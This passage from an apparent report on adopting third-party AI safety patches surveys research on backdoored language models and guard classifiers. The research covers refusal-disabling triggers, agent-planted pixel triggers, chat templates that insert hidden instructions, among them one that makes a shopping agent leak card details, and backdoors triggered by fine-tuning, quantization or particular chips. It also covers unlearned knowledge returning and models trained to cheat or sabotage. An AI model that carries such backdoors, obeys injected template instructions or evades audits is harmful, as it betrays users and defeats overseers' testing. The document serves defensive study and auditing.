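Some of this may be due to the rebuild, and newer attacks produce fewer harmful answers when the trigger is absent. Ke and colleagues tested their own method on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The edited model gave harmful answers to 89.0% of requests with the trigger and 6.0% without it, compared with 5.0% for the original model.

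An adopter who tests with prompts that the attacker didn't tune on may therefore notice a rise in harmful answers. But they would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, because the model would just look somewhat less safe than advertised.

### Backdoored guard models

Some suppliers leave the chat model unchanged and publish a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. An attacker who controls the guard doesn't have to modify the model it protects.

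Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had AI agents plant backdoors in five open-weight models that process images. Three were content moderation guards: LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2. The other two, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, answered questions about the text in documents. The agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edited the weights directly without training the models.

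The trigger was a faint pattern that changed each pixel of the image by at most four brightness levels, which a person would not notice. Anyone who knew the pattern could add it to a forbidden image, upload the image to a website that used the guard, and get it rated safe.

The attack success rate for the guards, meaning the share of images that the edited guard rated safe only when the pattern was added, ranged from 93% to 100% across three benchmarks. The edited guards' scores on clean images stayed within 0.02 of the originals', on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoors also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation policies that the agents had never seen.

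The document readers were supposed to answer "1337" to every triggered image, whatever the document contained, and did so for between 78% and 100% of them. The lowest figure came from a set of shop receipts, many of them tall and narrow, a shape on which the trigger worked less well. When the model failed to answer "1337" on these receipts, it always produced a garbled version of it rather than its normal answer.

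The agents changed at most 0.023% of a model's weights, and each completed run cost less than $30. Runs on the guards took 1 to 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, in which Mythos was editing LlavaGuard, but the other seven finished. The low price is slightly misleading because Dabholkar and colleagues gave the agents a prepared workspace with editing tools and automatic scoring, though somebody only has to build such a workspace once.

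Storing the edited models at lower precision did not reliably help. One backdoor in ShieldGemma 2 still worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, the edited QwenGuard lost its backdoor but gave malformed answers to nearly all clean images, while the unedited QwenGuard kept working. An edited guard deserves a closer look if it breaks at a lower precision where its base model still works.

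### What the audit found

Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether an agent could find the backdoors. The agent could read a model's weights but couldn't run the model, and it had no clean copy for comparison. It had to label each model as edited, unedited or undetermined. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones.

The paper does not state how many clean models the agent examined, so the absence of false positives is hard to interpret. If the agent examined only the five originals, an auditor that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them. The true positive rate is uncertain too. The attack runs produced seven backdoored models, and an auditor that catches only 65% of such models would catch all seven about one time in 20. Dabholkar and colleagues also didn't test any edits designed to escape the audit.

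The agent's notes are more useful than its score, because they describe what revealed the edits. A few layers contained unusually large weights, while the layers around them looked smooth. Some altered weights carried a signal through channels that the model otherwise barely used. Others pushed the output directly towards a word such as "Safe" and away from "Unsafe".

The audit has a more basic problem with safety patches. It tested whether anyone had edited the model, and an honest patch may well have done so. Han and Takahashi's rank-one safety adapter, for example, would probably look like an edit once merged into the weights. An adopter needs to know what the edit does. The push towards "Safe" helps here, because a patch advertised as making a guard stricter has no obvious need for it.

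### Gaps by topic, language and conversation length

The unedited guards in the same study were far from perfect. QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2 both scored 0.67 on UnsafeBench, which tests whether a guard can recognize unsafe images. Those errors involve no trigger, and anyone adopting a guard without a hidden exception would have to accept them.

How safe a model looks also depends on which requests the test includes. Before Yin and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B, it gave harmful answers to 1.4% of the StrongREJECT prompts but to 33.1% of the prompts in another collection, DAN. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 4.9% and 41.3%. Some of the DAN questions may be mild enough that a model could reasonably answer them, but a supplier who reported only the StrongREJECT result would still give a very incomplete picture of either model.

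Safety verdicts also vary widely by language. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 Indic languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. The verdicts for the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the problem. It seems to require all 12 verdicts to match. If so, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently, would score about as low. Also, some of the disagreements were refusals of harmless prompts. But the share of answers rated safe varied by more than 17% between languages, so an English test result doesn't carry over to other languages.

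*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures the refusal signal inside the models for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal that they produced in English. The models seem to understand the requests. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a model can detect that a request in a low-resource language is harmful and still not refuse it.

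Labels often hide these gaps. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage routinely turned out to be unsupported when the auditors examined a single language. It attributes this to developers apparently fixing the weaknesses that were easy to benchmark. That sounds plausible, and it suggests the gaps come from neglect more than bad faith.

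Safeguards can also weaken over long conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often over several turns than in a single prompt, including on the topics where models had resisted single prompts best. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds a similar decline in safety in models from different developers. It attributes the decline to a user who keeps pursuing the same harmful goal, and does not claim that length alone is responsible. A supplier who tests only first replies would miss the decline whatever its cause.

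### Refusals that fade after ordinary training

A safeguard can pass every test on delivery and still be easy to lose. Adopters often fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data, including general instructions, coding tasks, mathematics problems and medical exam questions. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

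Cao and colleagues trained 15 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA adapters, using 1,600 examples each. The original model answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. Nine of the trained versions answered between 34% and 59%, while the other six stayed below 1.5%. When asked how to rob a bank, a version trained on general instructions began to plan the robbery, while one trained on mathematics problems still refused. Fully fine-tuned versions answered even more of the harmful requests, between 53.5% and 84.4%.

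Much of the damage comes early. In the runs that weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them within the first 200 examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the loss of safety levelled off after as few as 100 examples.

The fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as it had in the original models, in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the separation was typically 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

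This resembles the failures in lower-resource languages, where models also recognize harm but don't refuse. It suggests the link between recognition and refusal is the fragile part of many safeguards. If so, a patch that strengthens only that link may work well at first but not last long.

Some fixes last longer than others. He, Jiang and colleagues (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, 2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. They measured how often a hint made the model switch from the right answer to the wrong one. They then compared ways to remove the habit, including their own reinforcement-learning method, PEARL.

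| Stage | Fine-tuning on honest answers | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| After the fix | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 new examples of cheating, instead of the reasoning examples | 35.5% | 21.8% |

A label stating a cheating rate of 6% would have been accurate at release but wrong by almost half after some benign training. The result is still respectable, because the original model followed the hint 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

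A safeguard's fragility makes its label false only if the supplier claimed or implied that the safeguard would last. Many labels don't mention durability, so an adopter who plans further training should assume that it might remove the refusals.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

Some suppliers make the stronger claim that the model no longer has certain dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove such knowledge. If it worked as described, even a successful jailbreak would achieve little, because the model would no longer contain the knowledge.

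Knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove often returns when the model is trained further. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that researchers restored most of one unlearned model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which deliberate retraining restored more than 88% of the knowledge, and adds that fine-tuning on a harmless, unrelated task can accidentally undo the removal.

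Newer unlearning methods resist relearning only a little better. In November 2026, *Where, What, and How to Forget* tested unlearned models on a multiple-choice exam about hazardous biology, after 100 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge. The model treated with the paper's own method scored 58.4%, compared with 64.5% for a standard method. The paper calls this "substantially suppressed", which is generous given that guessing scores about 25%.

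Supposedly forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which such knowledge reappeared when researchers sampled the model's answers at random instead of always taking its most likely words. A supplier who checked only the most likely answer could honestly believe that the knowledge was gone. Most of these labels would be more accurate if they said "suppressed" instead of "removed".

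### Damage outside the target

Fixing one behaviour can break another. He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, on a version of Qwen3-4B that had learned to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. On questions without hints it still got 39.5% right, down from 46.8% before the fix. An adopter who checked only the cheating rate and ordinary accuracy might accept this patch without noticing that the model gets almost every question with a hint wrong.

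*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a similar accident, which fits the formula for a backdoor although nobody planted one. In some unlearned models, the forgotten terms act like triggers, and answers get worse when one of them appears in a harmless question.

Direct editing also causes damage. Ke and colleagues tested JailbreakEdit, an older method for planting a refusal-disabling trigger, and found that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 15.8 percentage points. Their own edits changed MMLU scores by at most 0.3 points. This fits Youssef and colleagues' observation that newer editing methods do less damage.

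Editing a model can sometimes make it less safe. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports on edits to a single layer of older Llama-2 and Mistral models. These models already tended to give more harmful answers as pseudocode than as ordinary text, and the tendency was stronger after the edits. A supplier who edits a model for a good purpose and tests it only with ordinary questions could easily miss this.

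### The same gap from carelessness and from sabotage

Suppose two suppliers publish patches for the coding assistant from the earlier example. Both patched models refuse to write malware when asked in English but write it when asked in Hausa. Neither patch's label mentions languages. One supplier was careless. It had only English training data and never thought about other languages. The other is a saboteur who knew about the gap and left it open for people who would use it.

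A developer who deliberately hides an exception in a safety patch and one who leaves the same gap by accident could produce identical files if they trained on the same data with the same settings. Any evidence of intent would then have to come from outside the file.

The saboteur's training records might include Hausa examples that someone deleted before training, or a failed Hausa test that the model's description omits. But the supplier controls those records, and a saboteur could avoid creating such records by never collecting Hausa examples.

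The kind of gap is evidence too, and its strength depends on how often honest suppliers leave the same one. In terms of odds,

odds of sabotage after finding the gap = odds before × P(gap | sabotage) / P(gap | carelessness)

Suppose that one patch in 1,000 comes from a saboteur, that every saboteur leaves a gap in Hausa, and that half of all honest patches have the same gap. Finding the gap raises the probability of sabotage only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Now suppose that the refusals fail only after a particular random string, and that this happens by accident in one honest patch in 100,000. If every saboteur used such a string, finding one would raise the probability to 99%.

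The calculation depends on knowing how strange an honest accident can be, and the experiments above suggest it can be quite strange. In Cao and colleagues' study, 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset weakened refusals by at least 10 points with one random seed but not with another. The seed is the number that sets the order of chance events in training. A supplier could test the model from one run, publish the model from another run of the same recipe, and be honestly surprised by the difference.

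A supplier with good intentions can also create the gap. It may want to stop a model from refusing innocent questions, as Zhao and colleagues did with SafePatching, and train the model to answer them. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when this training also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

A mismatch between the weights and the supplier's description is better evidence of sabotage. If a supplier describes ordinary fine-tuning, but an audit finds a few sharp changes that push a guard towards "Safe" instead of many slight ones, the description is probably false, and carelessness doesn't explain it well. This catches only saboteurs who edit the weights directly, since leaving Hausa out of the training data wouldn't produce such changes.

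The adopter should reject either patch as it stands, whatever the supplier intended. Intent matters more if the adopter wants to repair the patch or has already been using it. A careless supplier's model may need only Hausa examples and another round of tests. A saboteur's model may have other exceptions that nobody has found, so the adopter should discard it and search old logs for requests that used the gap.

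The adopter will rarely have proof of intent, so they have to choose a default. Discarding a patch is usually easy because the base model is still there, so it makes sense to treat an unexplained narrow exception as sabotage. The same rule would be too harsh for a patch that fails to cover a language. The audit of Hausa, Swahili and French found such gaps so often that an adopter who treated each one as sabotage would have few suppliers left.

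## When the model that was tested is not the model that runs

An adopter always runs a model's weights together with other software and hardware. When a developer asks the coding assistant from the earlier example a question, a small program formats the question, and software called an inference engine runs the model's multiplications on a particular chip at some level of precision. The company may also have fine-tuned the patched model on its own code or merged a second patch into it. A test result describes the whole combination that the tester ran, so it may no longer apply if any part changes.

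*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a term from software security, the "time-of-check, time-of-use gap". In ordinary software, an attacker exploits the gap by swapping a file after the check. The gap is wider for models because their behaviour can change even if the file stays the same. An attacker can build a patch that responds to something the adopter does after testing, such as fine-tuning the model or moving it to another chip. The formula for a backdoor still covers these cases, but the trigger condition T now depends on how the adopter runs the model as well as on what the user types.

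### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous stream of text. The chat template is a small program that produces this stream and marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. It runs before every reply and can contain conditions and loops. The template comes with the download, and in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, it is stored in the same file as the weights, where few people look at it.

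Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, planted backdoors by changing only the template. If T is the original template and m is the conversation, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

π is a hidden instruction placed at the start of the text, where the model treats it as coming from whoever operates the system. A model with a backdoor in its weights behaves only approximately normally without the trigger. Here the second line holds exactly, because the model receives the same text as it would from the original template. No test that lacks the trigger can tell the two templates apart, however many prompts it uses.

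Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the template was altered and the question included the phrase "please answer precisely". Either change alone made little difference. The wrong answers were plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest. The attack worked about equally well on four inference engines, which makes sense because every engine passes the same altered text to the model.

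The attack also worked on agents. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker at checkout, then completed the purchase as usual. This happened in all four runs that reached the checkout page and in none of the three that didn't. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of triggered runs with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

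Qwen3-8B followed the hidden instruction in only 19.2% of triggered runs. Fogel and colleagues don't count the low rate as a safety feature, because in most of the runs where the model didn't follow the instruction, it either focused on the user's task or reached its output limit before it finished reasoning.

If a patch contains such a template, the fourth claim, that nothing else has changed, is false. If somebody other than the supplier repackaged the file, the first claim is false too. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the problem, because nobody has altered them. The poisoned files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans.

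People can read a template. The malicious block in these experiments was under ten lines, although a whole template can run to hundreds. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories of GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, so most templates must be copies. A reviewer can therefore compare a new template with the base model's official one and read only the differences. ThreatRoundup recommends that teams load a template they have already reviewed instead of the one in the file.

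Replacing the template can itself cause problems because, as Fogel and colleagues point out, a template can also enforce safety rules in a place that users cannot reach. If a supplier has put part of its safeguard there, an adopter who switches to the base model's template will remove that part without noticing. The adopter therefore needs to test the patched weights with the template that will be used in deployment.

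### The models found in November 2026

Attackers have used templates against the public too. The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün calls these "Victims" in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that the number of downloads is not the number of people. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

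An account called Mir2k published two of the models, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program for stealing passwords and recording keystrokes appended after the weights. Inference engines read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they skipped the program and the model ran normally. The template added a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a particular command, which would unpack and start the program if the user ran it.

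Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced both templates with malicious ones on 26 November. A reviewer who read the templates on the 25th would have found nothing wrong. A company can protect itself by pinning the version it reviewed, which means recording the exact revision and the file's SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) and refusing any file that doesn't match. A company that had done this on the 25th would not have received the malicious template. It would still have had the program at the end of the file, because pinning also keeps anything the reviewer missed.

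The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. When the user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

These were "uncensored" models rather than safety patches, and the malicious content was in their files and templates, not their learned weights. But the method works regardless of what the weights do, so someone could attach the same template to a genuine safety patch, which would still pass every test of its refusals.

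Rebuilding the file from the weights removes the hidden program. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can do this without changing the weights, but Cornelißen sensibly advises reading its code first, since it was only days old. An adopter can also start from weights in Safetensors, another file format, and convert them to GGUF themselves. The Safetensors loader rejects a file with unexplained extra bytes. Someone still has to read the template, because Safetensors models come with one in a separate file.

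The hub's virus scan would not have been an adequate substitute. Cornelißen reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about twice that even at 4 bits per parameter. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads.

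### Other incidents on the hubs

Configuration files can also be dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that appeared on 24 November. Its configuration pointed the loading software to code that stole passwords and keys. If a user had allowed the repository to run its own code, the theft would have begun before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the fake, and it ran the malicious code on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved. The security firm JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of real victims.

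Some attackers use the hubs only for their reputation. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that lead visitors to password-stealing software.

None of these reports describes a backdoor in the weights. A malware scan would miss one, but attackers probably also have less reason to plant one, since they can steal passwords with an ordinary program instead of retraining a model.

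### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. An attacker can also design a model so that fine-tuning makes it harmful. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave well as delivered but turn harmful once somebody else fine-tuned them. During training, they repeatedly simulated a later user's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that it would bring out the harmful behaviour. They did not need to know what data the user would choose.

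One experiment compared a compromised version of Llama-3.2-3B with Meta's official version. Both were fine-tuned on four harmless datasets, using 64,000 examples each time. The table shows the jailbreak rate, the share of harmful requests on which the safeguards failed.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Official model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
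| Coding | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical research questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

As delivered, the compromised model looked slightly safer than the official one, much like Ji and colleagues' backdoored Qwen2.5-7B. The third claim, that the patch makes the stated change, would be true at that point. The fourth would also seem true, because the harmful behaviour would not yet exist.

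The attack is harder to recognise because fine-tuning also weakens the official model, whose jailbreak rate rose from 4.4% to 42.7% after training on code. An adopter who sees the patched model refuse less often might therefore blame ordinary drift. To check, the adopter can fine-tune the base model on the same data and compare it with the patched one. If the data causes the damage, both models should degrade about equally. In this experiment they clearly did not, especially after training on mathematics. The comparison roughly doubles the amount of training, but it is the best way to tell whether the patch made the difference.

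Another experiment compromised models with hidden advertising, meant to make them start mentioning "McDonald" after fine-tuning. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did so in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after training on mathematics. After training on general instructions, the rate was only 0.6%, apparently because such examples work directly against the advertising. An adopter who tested only mathematical ability after the mathematics training could easily have missed the change. Repeating the original tests after fine-tuning would catch it if they included ordinary questions.

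Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a variant against which retesting is less effective. The adopter's own fine-tuning activates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a keyword, so a test without the keyword would miss it.

The attack lowered the model's test scores even before fine-tuning. The compromised Llama-3.2-3B solved 56.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68.5% for the official model, and its score on a coding test fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. Drops of that size should make an adopter suspicious of a patch that is supposed to affect only refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues call their compromised models "performant", which seems too favorable a description of this one. Their experiments used models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger ones.

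### Quantization and merging

Quantization can act as a trigger in much the same way. Suppose the software rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models can then differ in every weight and still be identical after rounding, so a full-precision model that passes every test can round to one that fails. Gloaguen and colleagues cite work by Egashira and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 in which quantization set off harmful behaviour in language models. Loose and colleagues point to a related attack involving compilers, which translate a model into a form that runs efficiently on particular hardware. The model behaved well before compilation and maliciously afterwards.

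Many adopters use a quantized file that the patch's supplier did not make. According to Fogel and colleagues, model developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into GGUF files, which account for about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face. If the same happens to a safety patch, the supplier's test results describe the full-precision version, while the company runs a file that a volunteer made. The first claim then fails for the company's file, even if the volunteer is honest and the patch is what its supplier says.

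A company can close that gap by quantizing the tested weights itself. But someone may have designed those weights to misbehave once rounded, so the company also has to repeat its tests on the quantized model. Rounding may not remove a backdoor that was already active, since one of Dabholkar and colleagues' backdoors survived even at 4 bits.

Merging creates a similar problem because weight changes add up. Suppose a neuron from the earlier formula has a gate score of −6 for a certain phrase, which leaves it almost silent, and each of two adapters raises the score by 5. With one adapter attached, the score is −1 and the soft switch gives −0.27. With both attached, the score is 4 and the switch gives 3.93. The neuron is active with both adapters, although it was nearly silent when either adapter was tested alone.

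This example is simplified, and an attacker would have to control both adapters or know one of them in advance. That is plausible if one is a popular public adapter. Task vectors are more complicated because people subtract them as well as add them. In *BADTV* (2025), Hsu and colleagues designed a backdoored task vector to work either way.

No supplier's label can cover every combination of patches. Ten patches for the same base model can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and nobody may have tested the one the adopter uses. Even if each supplier truthfully says that its patch changes nothing else, the merged model may do something that none of the patches does alone. Patches made in good faith can also interfere with each other, as the two prefixes that Arif and colleagues averaged did. The adopter therefore has to test the merged model and retest it whenever a patch changes.

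### The same weights on different chips

The last gap remains even if the adopter runs the same file as the tester, because different chips can produce slightly different results. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which often differs between chips. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 chip returned about 0.99999994, and an H100 returned about 0.99999905.

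Such differences are usually harmless, but a model can be trained to depend on them. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration with an Alibaba Qwen model and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the model ran on a Mac, typing "hello Mr Andersen" made the agent open Calculator, but on an A100 the same greeting produced only a polite reply. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

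CertiK traced the difference to extremely small numbers. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ should give 2⁻¹²⁹, and the A100 returned the right answer for all 4,096 test values, while the Mac returned zero every time. This difference can act as a switch in a model if one of its neurons produces a tiny value that stays nonzero on one machine and becomes zero on the other.

*Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which CertiK altered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its refusals depended on whether it ran on a Mac or an A100. The original model refused all 20 selected requests on both machines. The altered one still refused them on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained a standard refusal. On 18 further requests, the scoring program found signs of refusal in 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100.

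This demonstration was small, with 38 requests and one pair of machines. The program looked only for typical refusal phrases, so it did not measure whether the model actually gave harmful help. CertiK also has a commercial interest, since it provides security services, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). Even so, a difference between 17 and 0 is hard to attribute to chance, and other researchers have found similar effects.

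Loose and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their two machines were much more alike. They trained Qwen3-8B to write vulnerable code when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 and safe code when it ran on an NVIDIA H200. Before they added this payload, the model wrote vulnerable code 11.8% of the time on a set of difficult programming tasks. Afterward, the rate was 15.7% on the H200 and 49.0% on the A100. A company that tested the model on the H200 might notice a small decline in quality, but it would have little reason to expect the much higher rate on the A100.

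They ran the model on one request at a time, but a busy server usually processes several together, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Möller and colleagues tested this effect on backdoored image classifiers. Depending on the model and chips, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero. An adopter therefore cannot rely on a busy server for protection.

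Some changes to the model seem to help. Loose and colleagues built a simpler version that only emitted an invisible marker identifying the chip. Running it at 32-bit precision, or setting the smallest 10% of its weights to zero, reduced the marker's success rate from 100% to below 1% and barely affected general ability. They tested neither change on the version that wrote vulnerable code, and they acknowledge that an attacker who expected the defence might get around it. Möller and colleagues had no trouble building backdoors at 32-bit precision, so higher precision does not stop every backdoor.

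Further training works better against the image backdoors. After a single training step on clean data, at most 6% of them still worked. But further training also activates the attack that Gloaguen and colleagues describe, so an adopter has to finish any cleaning before the final round of tests.

A hardware backdoor makes the fourth claim false, but the first can remain true. The file is the one the supplier published, so neither a matching hash nor a valid signature would reveal the problem. The remedy is to test the model on the hardware that will run it, with the same inference engine and precision. Antipov reports that CertiK also recommends repeating the tests after any change of hardware, driver or engine. This could be inconvenient for a company that rents whichever chips are cheapest each week, but it need not be difficult. The backdoor that Loose and colleagues built needs no special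 phrase, so ordinary coding tests on an A100 would have a good chance of exposing it. If an attacker made the payload depend on both a chip and a secret phrase, the tester would need both the right machine and the phrase.

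## Testing a patched model by running it

A company that has downloaded a safer version of its coding assistant will normally start by running it. It might send the model a few hundred requests for malware and some ordinary programming tasks, then score the answers. If every answer is acceptable, the company may conclude that the model is safe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model in the test is the model that will run.
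2. The test prompts are a fair sample of the prompts the model will receive.
3. The scoring catches every bad answer.
4. No answer in the test was bad.
5. Therefore, bad answers will be rare in use.
6. Therefore, the model is safe.

Chat templates, quantization and different chips can all make the first premise false. The premise about scoring is doubtful when the bad behaviour is subtle. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the example of a backdoored model that writes database code with a security hole. A reader would notice the hole only if they knew about SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database.

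The premise about sampling is the weakest. It roughly holds for ordinary users if the company took its test prompts from its own logs, but not for an attacker who knows a trigger and will send exactly the prompts that the test lacked. The final step, from "rare" to "safe", fails for the same reason. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a billion is fairly safe if prompts arrive at random, but not if somebody knows which prompt it is.

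### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the assistant has an ordinary gap and writes malware in response to a share p of malware requests. If the company tests n independent requests, its chance of missing the gap is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a gap that affects 1% of requests, this is 37% with 100 tests, 5% with 300 and 0.7% with 500.

The same formula gives a limit on what a clean result can rule out. If n tests produced no failures, the largest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that p is about

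3/n

Three hundred clean answers support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but it would take three million clean answers to support a claim that it is below one in a million.

In the Lazarus attack, Zeng and colleagues saw no payload from their edited Nemotron model in 2,169 recorded sessions without the trigger, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.14%. One version did produce the payload at almost exactly that rate when it wrote its own text. Observing no failures in a test therefore doesn't show that a model never fails. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would have about 14 failures a day.

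The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A set of 1,000 prompts made by rewording 50 questions may provide little more evidence than the original 50, so the limit may be closer to 6% than to 0.3%. Imperfect scoring also raises the limit, which doubles if the scoring catches only half of the bad answers.

A limit for the whole test is also a poor guide to any small part of it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test prompts are in Hausa and the model passes all 1,000. The overall limit is 0.3%, but the limit for Hausa comes from only 10 prompts and is about 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 Hausa prompts, and another 300 for every other language the company cares about.

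### Why a secret trigger escapes these figures

Let r₀ be the rate of bad answers without the trigger and r₁ the rate with it. If a share t of the test prompts contains the trigger, the test measures

(1 − t)r₀ + t·r₁

When t is zero, r₁ drops out of the formula, so r₁ could have any value. For the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B that Ji and colleagues built, r₀ was 0.6% and r₁ was 100%.

A tester could try to raise t by guessing, but there are too many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of five-token strings is

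100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

Trying every string at a million per second would take more than 300 billion years. A billion random guesses would have about one chance in 10¹⁶ of including the right string. After those guesses, the 3/n rule would correctly put the failure rate on random strings below three in a billion, but that bound would be useless because the attacker isn't picking strings at random.

The count is too pessimistic for some triggers, since attackers often want one that comes up naturally. A date, a phrase such as "please answer precisely" or a common error message could easily appear in a large test. Some triggers aren't strings at all. One kind of backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) activates when the input passes a certain length, so a tester using long prompts would set it off by accident. Testers therefore have good reason to vary the length, dates, languages and tools in a test, though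 this won't help if the attacker chose a random string.

### What ordinary safety evaluation establishes

A safety evaluation estimates a model's average behaviour on prompts like those in the test. That is enough to check much of what a supplier promises, including whether the coding assistant now refuses ordinary requests for malware, how often it wrongly refuses innocent requests, and whether it has become worse at programming. The evaluation can also expose an accidental gap if the test includes the language or phrasing where the gap lies.

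Evaluations can catch some deliberate sabotage too. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the auditing methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that had learned to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign models. But the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Two benign models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since an auditor that wrongly flags half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time.

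Finding a backdoor that does hide takes a search designed for the purpose.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

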